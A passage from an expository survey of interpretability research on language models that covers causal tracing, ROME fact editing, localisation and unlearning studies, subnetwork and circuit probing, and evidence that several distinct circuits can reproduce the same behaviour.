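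The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 real facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

### From a restored state to a weight matrix

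The residual stream is a running total of earlier layers' outputs, so restoring it at layer 15 does not show which of those layers supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

They also restored states in the residual stream while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The low states evidently act through the MLP layers that follow them, and the higher states already include those layers' contribution. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

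Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They had only manipulated activations, so to test whether the weights of those MLP layers store the facts, they tried to rewrite a fact by changing the weights, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

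An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by a second matrix, $W$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory of paired vectors. The key $k$ is the pattern of activations that identifies a subject, and the value $v = Wk$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. Average the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random prefixes. This gives the key $k_*$.
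2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the landmark does not turn into something else.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to the other pairs.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T},\qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}.$$

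The matrix $C$ records how strongly the neurons respond to ordinary text and which ones respond together. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have average squared activations of 4 and 1, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$. A subject whose key uses only the first neuron gets 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the change intended for the Space Needle, and one that uses only the second gets 80%. Without $C$, each would get 50%. ROME therefore puts most of the change on the neuron that other text uses less.

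"Rank-one" means that the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. The edit is local to one layer and one direction of its input, but it can alter every entry of $W$ (about 10 million in GPT-2 XL).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer, and how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

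| Edit | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrases | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits worked best at the last subject token and in middle layers, which matched the averaged tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. The stored associations run in only one direction, so changing which landmark the model names for Seattle requires a second edit. A successor method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts.

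### Tracing does not predict where edits work

The match between tracing and editing results was in averages across facts. If tracing shows where the model stores a particular fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for individual facts.

They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and calculated a rewrite score:

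$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit (layers 4–9). Edits within that range still worked. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers.

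Hase and colleagues also used $R^2$ to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean they could predict all of it.

| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once you know which layer someone edited, tracing adds 0.001.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, the result also held for paraphrases and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise.

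### Possible explanations for the gap

Tracing may find where information passes through the network rather than where the weights store it or where an edit can best change it. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that tracing locates only the area related to the subject, not the whole fact. This fits the method's design, which adds noise only to the subject.

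Hase and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, namely that inserting a false answer is too unlike tracing for the two to agree. They designed four other editing tasks:

- *Tracing reversal* makes the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run.
- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact amplification* raises the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact forcing* raises the probability of the true answer when the subject is noisy, as tracing does.

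The researchers tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The edited layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most, about 3 points, in fact forcing with fine-tuning, so the noisy input accounts for a little of the gap. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

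A second explanation is that an edit to one layer can override a fact stored in others. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so if the layers that store the fact add 5 to the score for "Seattle" and an edited layer adds 12 to the score for "Paris", the model answers "Paris" even though the original fact is still stored. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, citing evidence that exchanging layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which would make it surprising if an edit could override a fact from a distant layer. They did not test this explanation in any of their four tasks and left it to future work.

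The fact may also be spread over several layers, in which case editing one layer could not match the tracing results. The four tasks alone did not test this, but the editing methods partly did. The editing and tracing results did not agree more closely when five layers were edited at once, to match the five that tracing restored, or when the analysis was limited to facts whose tracing effects fell in a few layers. Spreading alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

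### Finding memorised passages

If edit success is a poor test of localisation, researchers need another one. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two tests, both for text that a model can recite.

In the first test, Chang and colleagues made models memorise text using a known set of neurons. They took 156 definitions of things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each definition, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the definition. They then tested whether a localisation method could find those neurons.

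The best method, Hard Concrete, comes from pruning. It freezes the model and learns a mask over all the neurons at once, with a reward for reproducing the passage and a penalty for each neuron it keeps. In three of four models, it found more than 80% of the neurons that stored the passage when those made up 0.1% of all neurons and the method could select 0.5%.

The second test uses passages that models memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows where these are stored, so the researchers switched off the neurons each method chose and measured the damage. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL with 0.5% of neurons switched off. Accuracy is the share of the passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

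| Method | Accuracy lost on the passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slimming (learned mask) | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Hard Concrete (learned mask) | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Zero-Out (one neuron at a time) | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and measures the damage directly. However, removing its top-ranked neurons together does less damage than removing those chosen by a learned mask. The effects of removing individual neurons don't simply add up, and Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they score neurons jointly.

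None of the methods found neurons that served only one passage. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected lowered the target passage's score by 57.7 points and other passages' scores by 14.7. Removing the neurons for one postal address damaged other addresses, and there was similar damage among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The experiment cannot show whether the method fails to isolate the right neurons or the model uses the same ones for related texts.

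The passages were also spread across layers. Switching off the same number of neurons in a single layer erased much less of the passage, except in layer 1, where it also heavily damaged other passages. Chang and colleagues caution that reciting a text differs from knowing a fact, which a model can word in many ways.

### Does localisation help unlearning?

More recent work mostly concerns unlearning, which aims to remove information rather than just replace an answer. As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that the choice of which weights to edit matters little for changing a model's output but may matter more for whether the change lasts. Existing methods are bad at finding the right weights, even when researchers have deliberately stored the information in known weights.

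Fine-tuning brought back much of the harmful behaviour that B-TAP had removed, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also quickly undoes standard unlearning. A freshly initialised network trained to imitate the unlearned model relearns what was removed much more slowly. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, argue that tests of unlearning should examine a model's parameters as well as its behaviour.

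Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation does help if it finds the MLP layers that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream. In their account, later components then turn the fact into an answer. Causal tracing tends to pick out these later components because they affect the output most directly, but editing them blocks only one route to the answer and leaves the fact in the residual stream.

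To find the lookup step for athletes and their sports, the researchers trained probes on each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion weights to give the wrong sport for certain athletes, updating either those layers or the same number of weights in locations chosen by other methods. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge when causal tracing had chosen the location, compared with about 20% for the lookup layers. This relearning test was informative for only one of their tasks, because in the others relearning was either too easy or too hard whatever the location.

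In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose which weights would store a set of facts, so they did not have to find them. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors while updating only the outgoing weights of a random 10% of MLP neurons. They then applied four unlearning methods, either to those weights or to those of a different random 10%. The balance between forgetting the target facts and retaining the rest was statistically indistinguishable in every comparison, with all p-values above 0.3. For one method on Llama, the score was 0.619 with the true location and 0.625 with the wrong one. Five runs per condition could miss a small advantage, but most of the measured differences were tiny. In this setting, many different sets of weights can each be edited to suppress a fact.

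Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted personal details of invented people in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used unlearning methods to try to remove the data for three of the groups. They measured precision as the chance that a method's changes would single out a randomly chosen target weight over a randomly chosen other weight, so guessing scores 0.5.

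On email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, while a simple method given the true locations scored 0.915. Judged by the model's answers, SimNPO made it forget almost as well. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked again, up to 200 times per person, the model treated with the true locations leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO protected numerical details, such as phone numbers, equally well.

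The two studies with planted facts are compatible. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention straight after unlearning, and on similar measures Boglioni and colleagues also found that knowing the location helped only slightly. But the method that used the true locations also had a different training objective from the other methods, so its resistance to relearning may not come from location alone. Planted facts may also be easier to localise than naturally learned ones. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories very locally, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

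Tracing can still help in choosing among MLP layers. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studied models that process images and text. Of the options tested, only updating the MLP layers with the strongest tracing effects combined substantial forgetting with high retention. Updating random layers caused forgetting only as retention collapsed. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but updating them barely reduced recall, so a strong tracing effect is not enough to identify a good place to intervene.

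The location can also change during editing. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion weights and recomputed the circuits for several tasks during training. The circuits shifted substantially, even for tasks the models already did well, and attention components moved much more than MLP components. Chen and colleagues argue that locating weights before training appears to work mainly because researchers have tried it on factual tasks, which rely on MLP layers. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats evidence about where a model stores a fact as only one input in deciding where to intervene.

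## Probing a model by searching for a subnetwork

Most probes are small classifiers that researchers add on top of a model. They can instead look for the classifier inside the model, by switching off weights until the remaining ones perform the task.

### Two weaknesses of ordinary probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. She runs the model on sentences whose words already have labels, records the vector $h$ for each word at some layer, and fits a score for each label $t$:

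$$\text{score}_t = w_t\cdot h + b_t.$$

Training this linear probe adjusts only $w_t$ and $b_t$, and the model's own weights stay fixed. If the right label usually gets the highest score on new sentences, the vectors contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. An MLP probe adds a layer of hidden neurons and can extract information stored in more complicated ways.

The first weakness is that a probe may learn the task itself. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) notes that a simple probe can miss information that is there, while a complex one can pick up spurious correlations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe was right 31.9% of the time, and an attention probe, which also learns how much weight to give each token, was right 88.0% of the time. An attention probe trained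 on random labels scored 28.2%, about the level of guessing, so the researchers concluded that the one trained on true labels was reading out information the model already had. This control is weaker than it looks, because random labels follow no rule, and even a probe that could learn the task from true labels would fail on them. A stricter control keeps the true labels and randomises the model.

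The second weakness is that a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traced which transcoder features in Gemma-2 2B contributed to a probe's toxicity score and which contributed to the next token. Ablating the features that served only the probe lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating the features that served only the next token changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the token in 25% of cases.

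### Making on/off switches trainable

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, addressed the first weakness. They studied BERT, a language model with 110 million weights that reads a whole sentence at once and produces a vector for each token. They froze its weights and trained a mask over them, so that the remaining subnetwork performed a linguistic task. They also trained a small classification layer, the head, which is still needed to turn the final vectors into labels.

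Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch that is either 0 or 1, because such a switch has no slope. A switch that can take any value in between has a slope, but training might leave it at 0.4, which rescales a weight instead of keeping or deleting it. Cao and colleagues used the hard concrete distribution, the same device that later helped other researchers find neurons with planted definitions. Each switch has a trainable number $\theta$, and at each training step the method sets the switch $Z$ as follows:

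1. Draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $S = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\right]\right)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how sharply it does so.
3. Stretch the result and cut off the ends: $Z = \min(1, \max(0,\ 1.2S - 0.1))$.

The third step turns every $S$ below 1/12 into exactly 0 and every $S$ above 11/12 into exactly 1. The model then uses $Zw$ in place of the weight $w$. If $\beta$ is 2/3, for example, a switch with $\theta = 0$ is fully off in 17% of draws, fully on in 17% and somewhere in between in the rest. At $\theta = 4$ it is fully on in 92% of draws, and at $\theta = -4$ it is fully off in 92%. In the draws that land in between, $Z$ has a nonzero slope with respect to $\theta$, so training can push $\theta$ up or down.

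Without further pressure, the method would have no reason to switch off a weight that does no harm. Cao and colleagues therefore minimised

$$\text{average loss} + \lambda\,\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}P(Z_i\neq 0),\qquad P(Z_i\neq 0)=\sigma(\theta_i+\beta\log 11),$$

where $d$ is the number of switches and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. They kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant.

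### Counting complexity in bits

To compare different kinds of probe, Cao and colleagues counted the bits needed to transmit each probe's parameters. A switch takes one bit. An MLP probe's parameters are real numbers, and the number of bits they take depends on their precision, so the researchers reported a range from 1 to 32 bits per parameter.

They then varied both kinds of probe. In the mask, one switch could control a whole matrix, a neuron or a single weight. They counted 72 matrices in BERT, so the coarsest mask takes 72 bits, while a mask over single weights takes tens of millions. For the MLP probe, they limited the rank $r$ of its hidden layer, which has $2\times768\times r$ parameters. Even at $r=1$ that is 1,536 parameters, so the simplest MLP probe takes over 20 times as many bits as the coarsest mask.

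The subnetwork probe was more accurate than the MLP probe at every level of complexity, even when the researchers counted each MLP parameter as only one bit. For part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, the subnetwork probe stayed accurate with 72 bits, while the MLP probe's accuracy had already dropped steeply at about 20,000 bits.

A 72-bit mask can store almost nothing about the 12,541 training sentences, so it can hardly have learned these tasks itself. But the probe also includes a head with thousands of trained weights, which the 72 bits don't count. The bit count therefore limits only what the search for a subnetwork can learn.

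### Trained and random models

The stricter control was to probe two versions of BERT with random weights. One kept the trained word vectors but had random layers above them, and the other was random throughout. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, dependency parsing (working out which word each word depends on, and how) and recognising names of people, places and organisations. The masks in this comparison had one switch per neuron. All scores are out of 100.

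| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
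| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

Fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and its scores on random models show how much a flexible method can learn from the labels alone. The subnetwork probe beat the MLP probe on the trained model in all three tasks. On random models, it scored lower than the MLP probe in only three of six cases, and by a wide margin only for names in the fully random model. The gap between trained and random models was still wider for the subnetwork probe than for the MLP probe in all six. Part-of-speech scores stay high with random layers because the word alone is often enough to identify its part of speech.

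A stronger sparsity penalty can make the probe more selective. When Cao and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 5, the score for names fell by 3.5 points in trained BERT and by 7.9 in the fully random model. At $\lambda = 125$, the highest value they tried, the score in trained BERT also dropped sharply, to 50.7.

The mask also shows where in the model a subnetwork lies. Cao and colleagues used the strongest penalty that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the surviving weights in each layer's attention heads. In trained BERT, the part-of-speech subnetwork lay lowest, then the one for parsing, then the one for names. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a separate classifier at each layer. In the model with random layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly, so the search alone doesn't produce the order.

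These results show only that the surviving weights are sufficient for the task when the others are masked. In the whole model, the same weights receive different inputs and may do something else. Masking can even find working subnetworks in untrained networks. Other researchers later used the same kind of mask to search for circuits, where the subnetwork has to reproduce the model's own behaviour.

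### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) address the second weakness, that the model may not use what a probe finds, in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*. Their method starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate variable, a quantity the model might compute on the way to its answer. For instance, to complete "the keys to the cabinet", a model might first determine that the subject is plural and then assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

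Circuit probing freezes the model and learns a mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP layer. If the surviving neurons compute the variable, the vectors they add to the residual stream should form one cluster for each of its values. The mask therefore minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{\cos(v_i,v_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\cos(v_i,v_k)}}+\lambda\times(\text{neurons kept}),$$

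where $v_i$ is the masked layer's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is the value of the variable, and $\cos$ is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Take four examples, two singular and two plural. If all the vectors are at right angles, each fraction is 1/3. If the singular vectors point one way and the plural ones the opposite way, it rises to 0.79. The switches here are not random. Each is $\sigma(\beta s)$ with a trainable $s$, and $\beta$ grows during training until every switch is practically 0 or 1.

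The researchers then test the circuit in two ways. First, they pick one output vector at random for each value of the variable and classify new examples by the nearest of these vectors, so there is no trained head that could learn the task itself. Second, they ablate the circuit and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

Their first example is a one-layer transformer that computes $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113, the remainder after division by 113. Since $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$, the model could do this in two ways. With $a=5$ and $b=3$, it could compute 25 − 9 or 8 × 2, and both give 16. The model answers all test questions correctly, so its outputs cannot reveal which method it uses. Circuit probing of the attention layer gave these results:

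| Variable | Accuracy of the circuit probe | Layer's parameters in the circuit | Model's accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | 99% | 53.3% | 0.8% |
| $-b^2$ | 99% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| $a+b$ | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| $a-b$ | 1% | 0% | 100% |

The model evidently squares and subtracts. The search found no subnetwork for $a+b$ or $a-b$, because the sparsity penalty removed every neuron. The ablations are the weakest part of the evidence, because deleting half of the only attention layer might ruin the model whatever those weights compute. Further training provides better evidence, since the model learned to compute $a^2$ faster than a randomly initialised one, and $a+b$ more slowly.

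Ordinary probes gave the same answer in this example, but not when the task was $a^2+b$. The model doesn't need $b^2$ for that task, yet a linear probe decoded it with 100% accuracy, since anything that identifies $b$ also determines $b^2$. Circuit probing reached 54.9%. Recognising the input alone would score 50%, because two inputs share each nonzero square (2 and 111 both give 4) and the single reference vector comes from one of them. The linear probe also decoded $a^2$ almost from the start of training, whereas the circuit for $a^2$ formed gradually. That circuit was largely complete before epoch 10,000, and the model's accuracy on new questions became nearly perfect at epoch 17,500.

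Ablating the supposed circuit for $b^2$ also destroyed the model's accuracy, although the model does not need $b^2$. Lepori and colleagues respond that this circuit had already failed the first test, so nobody could predict what deleting it would do. Ablation is informative only after the circuit has been shown to compute the variable.

They also used the method to test whether variables could be ablated separately. One model learned two tasks that both used the variable $a$ modulo 29, and each task also needed a second variable of its own. Ablating the circuit for the shared variable reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 4%. Ablating the circuit for the first task's own variable reduced accuracy to 3% on the first task and 28% on the second. Ablating the circuit for the second task's own variable reduced it to 5% on the second task and 48% on the first. To get even this partial separation,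 they had to restrict the ablation to one of the layer's matrices, because the two circuits overlapped almost completely in another.

In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues located the circuit for subject–verb agreement in the attention block of layer 6. Ablating it made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with more distracting nouns than those used for the search. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the rest of that block did not hurt its performance. A linear probe could decode whether a noun was singular or plural throughout most of the network, so it did not single out a location.

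In the larger GPT-2 medium, no single circuit was necessary for subject–verb agreement. Several layers may compute the subject's number redundantly, and a method that masks one layer at a time cannot delete all of those circuits at once. Lepori and colleagues therefore say their method can provide evidence that a model performs a computation, but not that it doesn't.

### A subnetwork that generalises better than its model

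Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, looked for a subnetwork that does the model's own task better than the whole model does. In the experiments so far, the subnetwork did something that the whole model could also do or that nobody had trained it for. Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. Kumon and Yanaka trained small transformers on 80,000 sentences, either to translate English into Japanese or to turn sentences into logical formulas. In these sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the tests, such phrases described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

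| Task | New position | Whole model correct | Subnetwork correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Kumon and Yanaka conclude that part of the trained model already contains a way to handle the new sentences. But the first weakness of probing applies here too, because the masks may have learned this themselves. Kumon and Yanaka trained them on sentences with the new structure (though not the ones in the test), with a switch for every weight, and the masks kept roughly 50–70% of the weights in each layer. Such a mask has far more than 72 bits in which to learn something new. They cite evidence from Cao and colleagues that masks learn little by themselves, but report no comparison with a random model. The low score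 for subjects in logical formulas does show that masking couldn't produce just any behaviour.

They also tested how the subnetworks worked by erasing grammatical information from the activations at every layer. In most cases, erasing all information about phrase structure or about which words depend on which brought accuracy close to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects did much less damage to the subnetwork that handled those phrases. A solution that built up meaning by grammatical rules should have failed completely, so the subnetwork was partly relying on something else.

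### Probing only selected parts

Researchers can also test which parts of a model affect its output, then give a probe only those parts. A probe with fewer inputs has less room to overfit, and its success is better evidence about what the model uses, but it may miss information stored elsewhere. The test should come before the probing, because choosing parts by how well they support a probe may select parts the model doesn't use. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that whether a model's answer is correct can be decoded from several attention heads, but that altering the activation changes the answer for only a few of them.

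The most direct test of such a restriction comes from Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*. Two language models judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether a program was correct, and the researchers tried to predict when this verdict was right. First they searched one layer for a small set of directions that controls the verdict. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the model's hidden states for two different programs, they replace the first with

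$$h_b + RR^{\mathsf T}(h_s - h_b),$$

where the columns of $R$ are the directions. This copies the second program's values along those directions and leaves the rest of the first state alone. Training adjusts $R$ until the model gives the second program's verdict. The probe then receives only $R^{\mathsf T}h$, the state's values along the chosen directions.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they trained the probe on programs in one language and tested it on another, the restricted probe for Qwen3-Coder beat the best method without causal selection by 0.04 on average. The gain was not consistent in the other model, gpt-oss, or when the test programs came from a different benchmark. Selection by causal effect can make a probe more robust, but the evidence so far is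 limited to one model and a change of programming language.

Other results suggest that restriction matters mainly when the test data differ from the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes on most layers did about equally well on familiar data, but those on middle layers held up better than those on early or final layers as the data changed. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) reduced each attention head to one number for how widely it spreads its attention. The plain average over all heads, with no training, predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.736. A probe trained on full hidden states did only slightly better in new domains, scoring 0.739. Neither study selected parts by their causal effect, so the results are evidence about overfitting rather than about what the model uses.

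Restricting a probe to part of a model loses accuracy when the information is spread out. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer of six models to predict whether a statement was true. Averaging the scores from all layers beat the best single layer, chosen on the training data, in all 18 comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.052 AUROC. Within a layer, the choice of attention head hardly mattered, and a random head came within 0.007 of the best one. With a sixteenth of the training data, learned layer weights overfitted and did worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 0.092.

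A probe may also work well on a small selection of activations when others carry the same information. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained probes to recognise text from six language models. Probes on 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 recorded activations were 86.5–97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5–98.8% for probes on all of them. Replacing the selected activations with their averages barely reduced the full probe's accuracy, so the remaining activations held the same information. Copying the selected activations' values from AI-written text into human-written text changed the probe's classification in only 1–8% of cases, although this was at least ten times as often as for random activations. These interventions altered the input to the probe, not BERT's own computation, so they do not show what BERT uses.

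*H-Neurons* (2025) used a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, and proposed that the few neurons whose weights stay nonzero drive hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two models with 4 billion weights. On trivia questions, nine of Gemma 3's 348,160 neurons were enough to detect hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.81. Switching off those nine lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

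Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. Resampling the training data changed the selection considerably, with an average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69 out of 1. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, this kind of penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. The selected neurons were good enough to detect hallucinations, but others could probably have taken their place.

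## Different subnetworks that reproduce the same behaviour

Researchers often speak of *the* circuit for a task, as if every careful search would find the same parts (the uniqueness assumption). The nine neurons that detected hallucinations in Gemma 3 were already a reason to doubt this, because other neurons could probably have replaced them. In 2026 several groups tested the assumption by looking for second and third circuits for the same task.

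### Two circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, mainly in GPT-2 small. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the output, the MLP layers and the parts of each attention head. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges, with the values carried by all the others set to zero.

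A circuit $C$ is faithful within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\text{accuracy}(C)\ \ge\ \text{accuracy}(\text{whole model})-\varepsilon.$$

Two different circuits that both meet this condition disprove uniqueness, but only trivially if they differ by one edge in a thousand. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure the overlap, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

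$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose circuit A has edges 1 to 5 and circuit B has edges 5 to 9. They share one of the nine edges, so the overlap is 1/9, or 11%. If B has edges 2 to 6 instead, they share four of six edges, and the overlap is 67%, even though each circuit has only one edge that the other lacks.

Chen and colleagues found the first circuit with an existing method, DiscoGP, which trains an on/off switch for every edge, much as subnetwork probing does for weights. The method rewards accuracy, penalises extra edges, and favours circuits whose removal makes the model fail. To find a rival, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

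$$\frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $R$ is the set of edges already used, $|E|$ is the total number of edges, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma(l_e)$ rises towards 1 as training favours keeping edge $e$. The search can reuse edges in $R$, but doing so increases the penalty.

This produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one, and they shared 96 edges. The table shows this task and four of the other eight benchmarks. Its last column gives the overlap between two circuits found with different random seeds and without the penalty.

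| Task | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Overlap | Overlap without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an object to the right person | 100% | 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 96.0% | 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98.0% | 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| "These eyes", not "these eye" | 100% | 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Variable names in Python documentation | 98.9% | 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

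Repeated searches in Pythia-160M also produced circuits with few edges in common, though these were less accurate (about 80% on the names).

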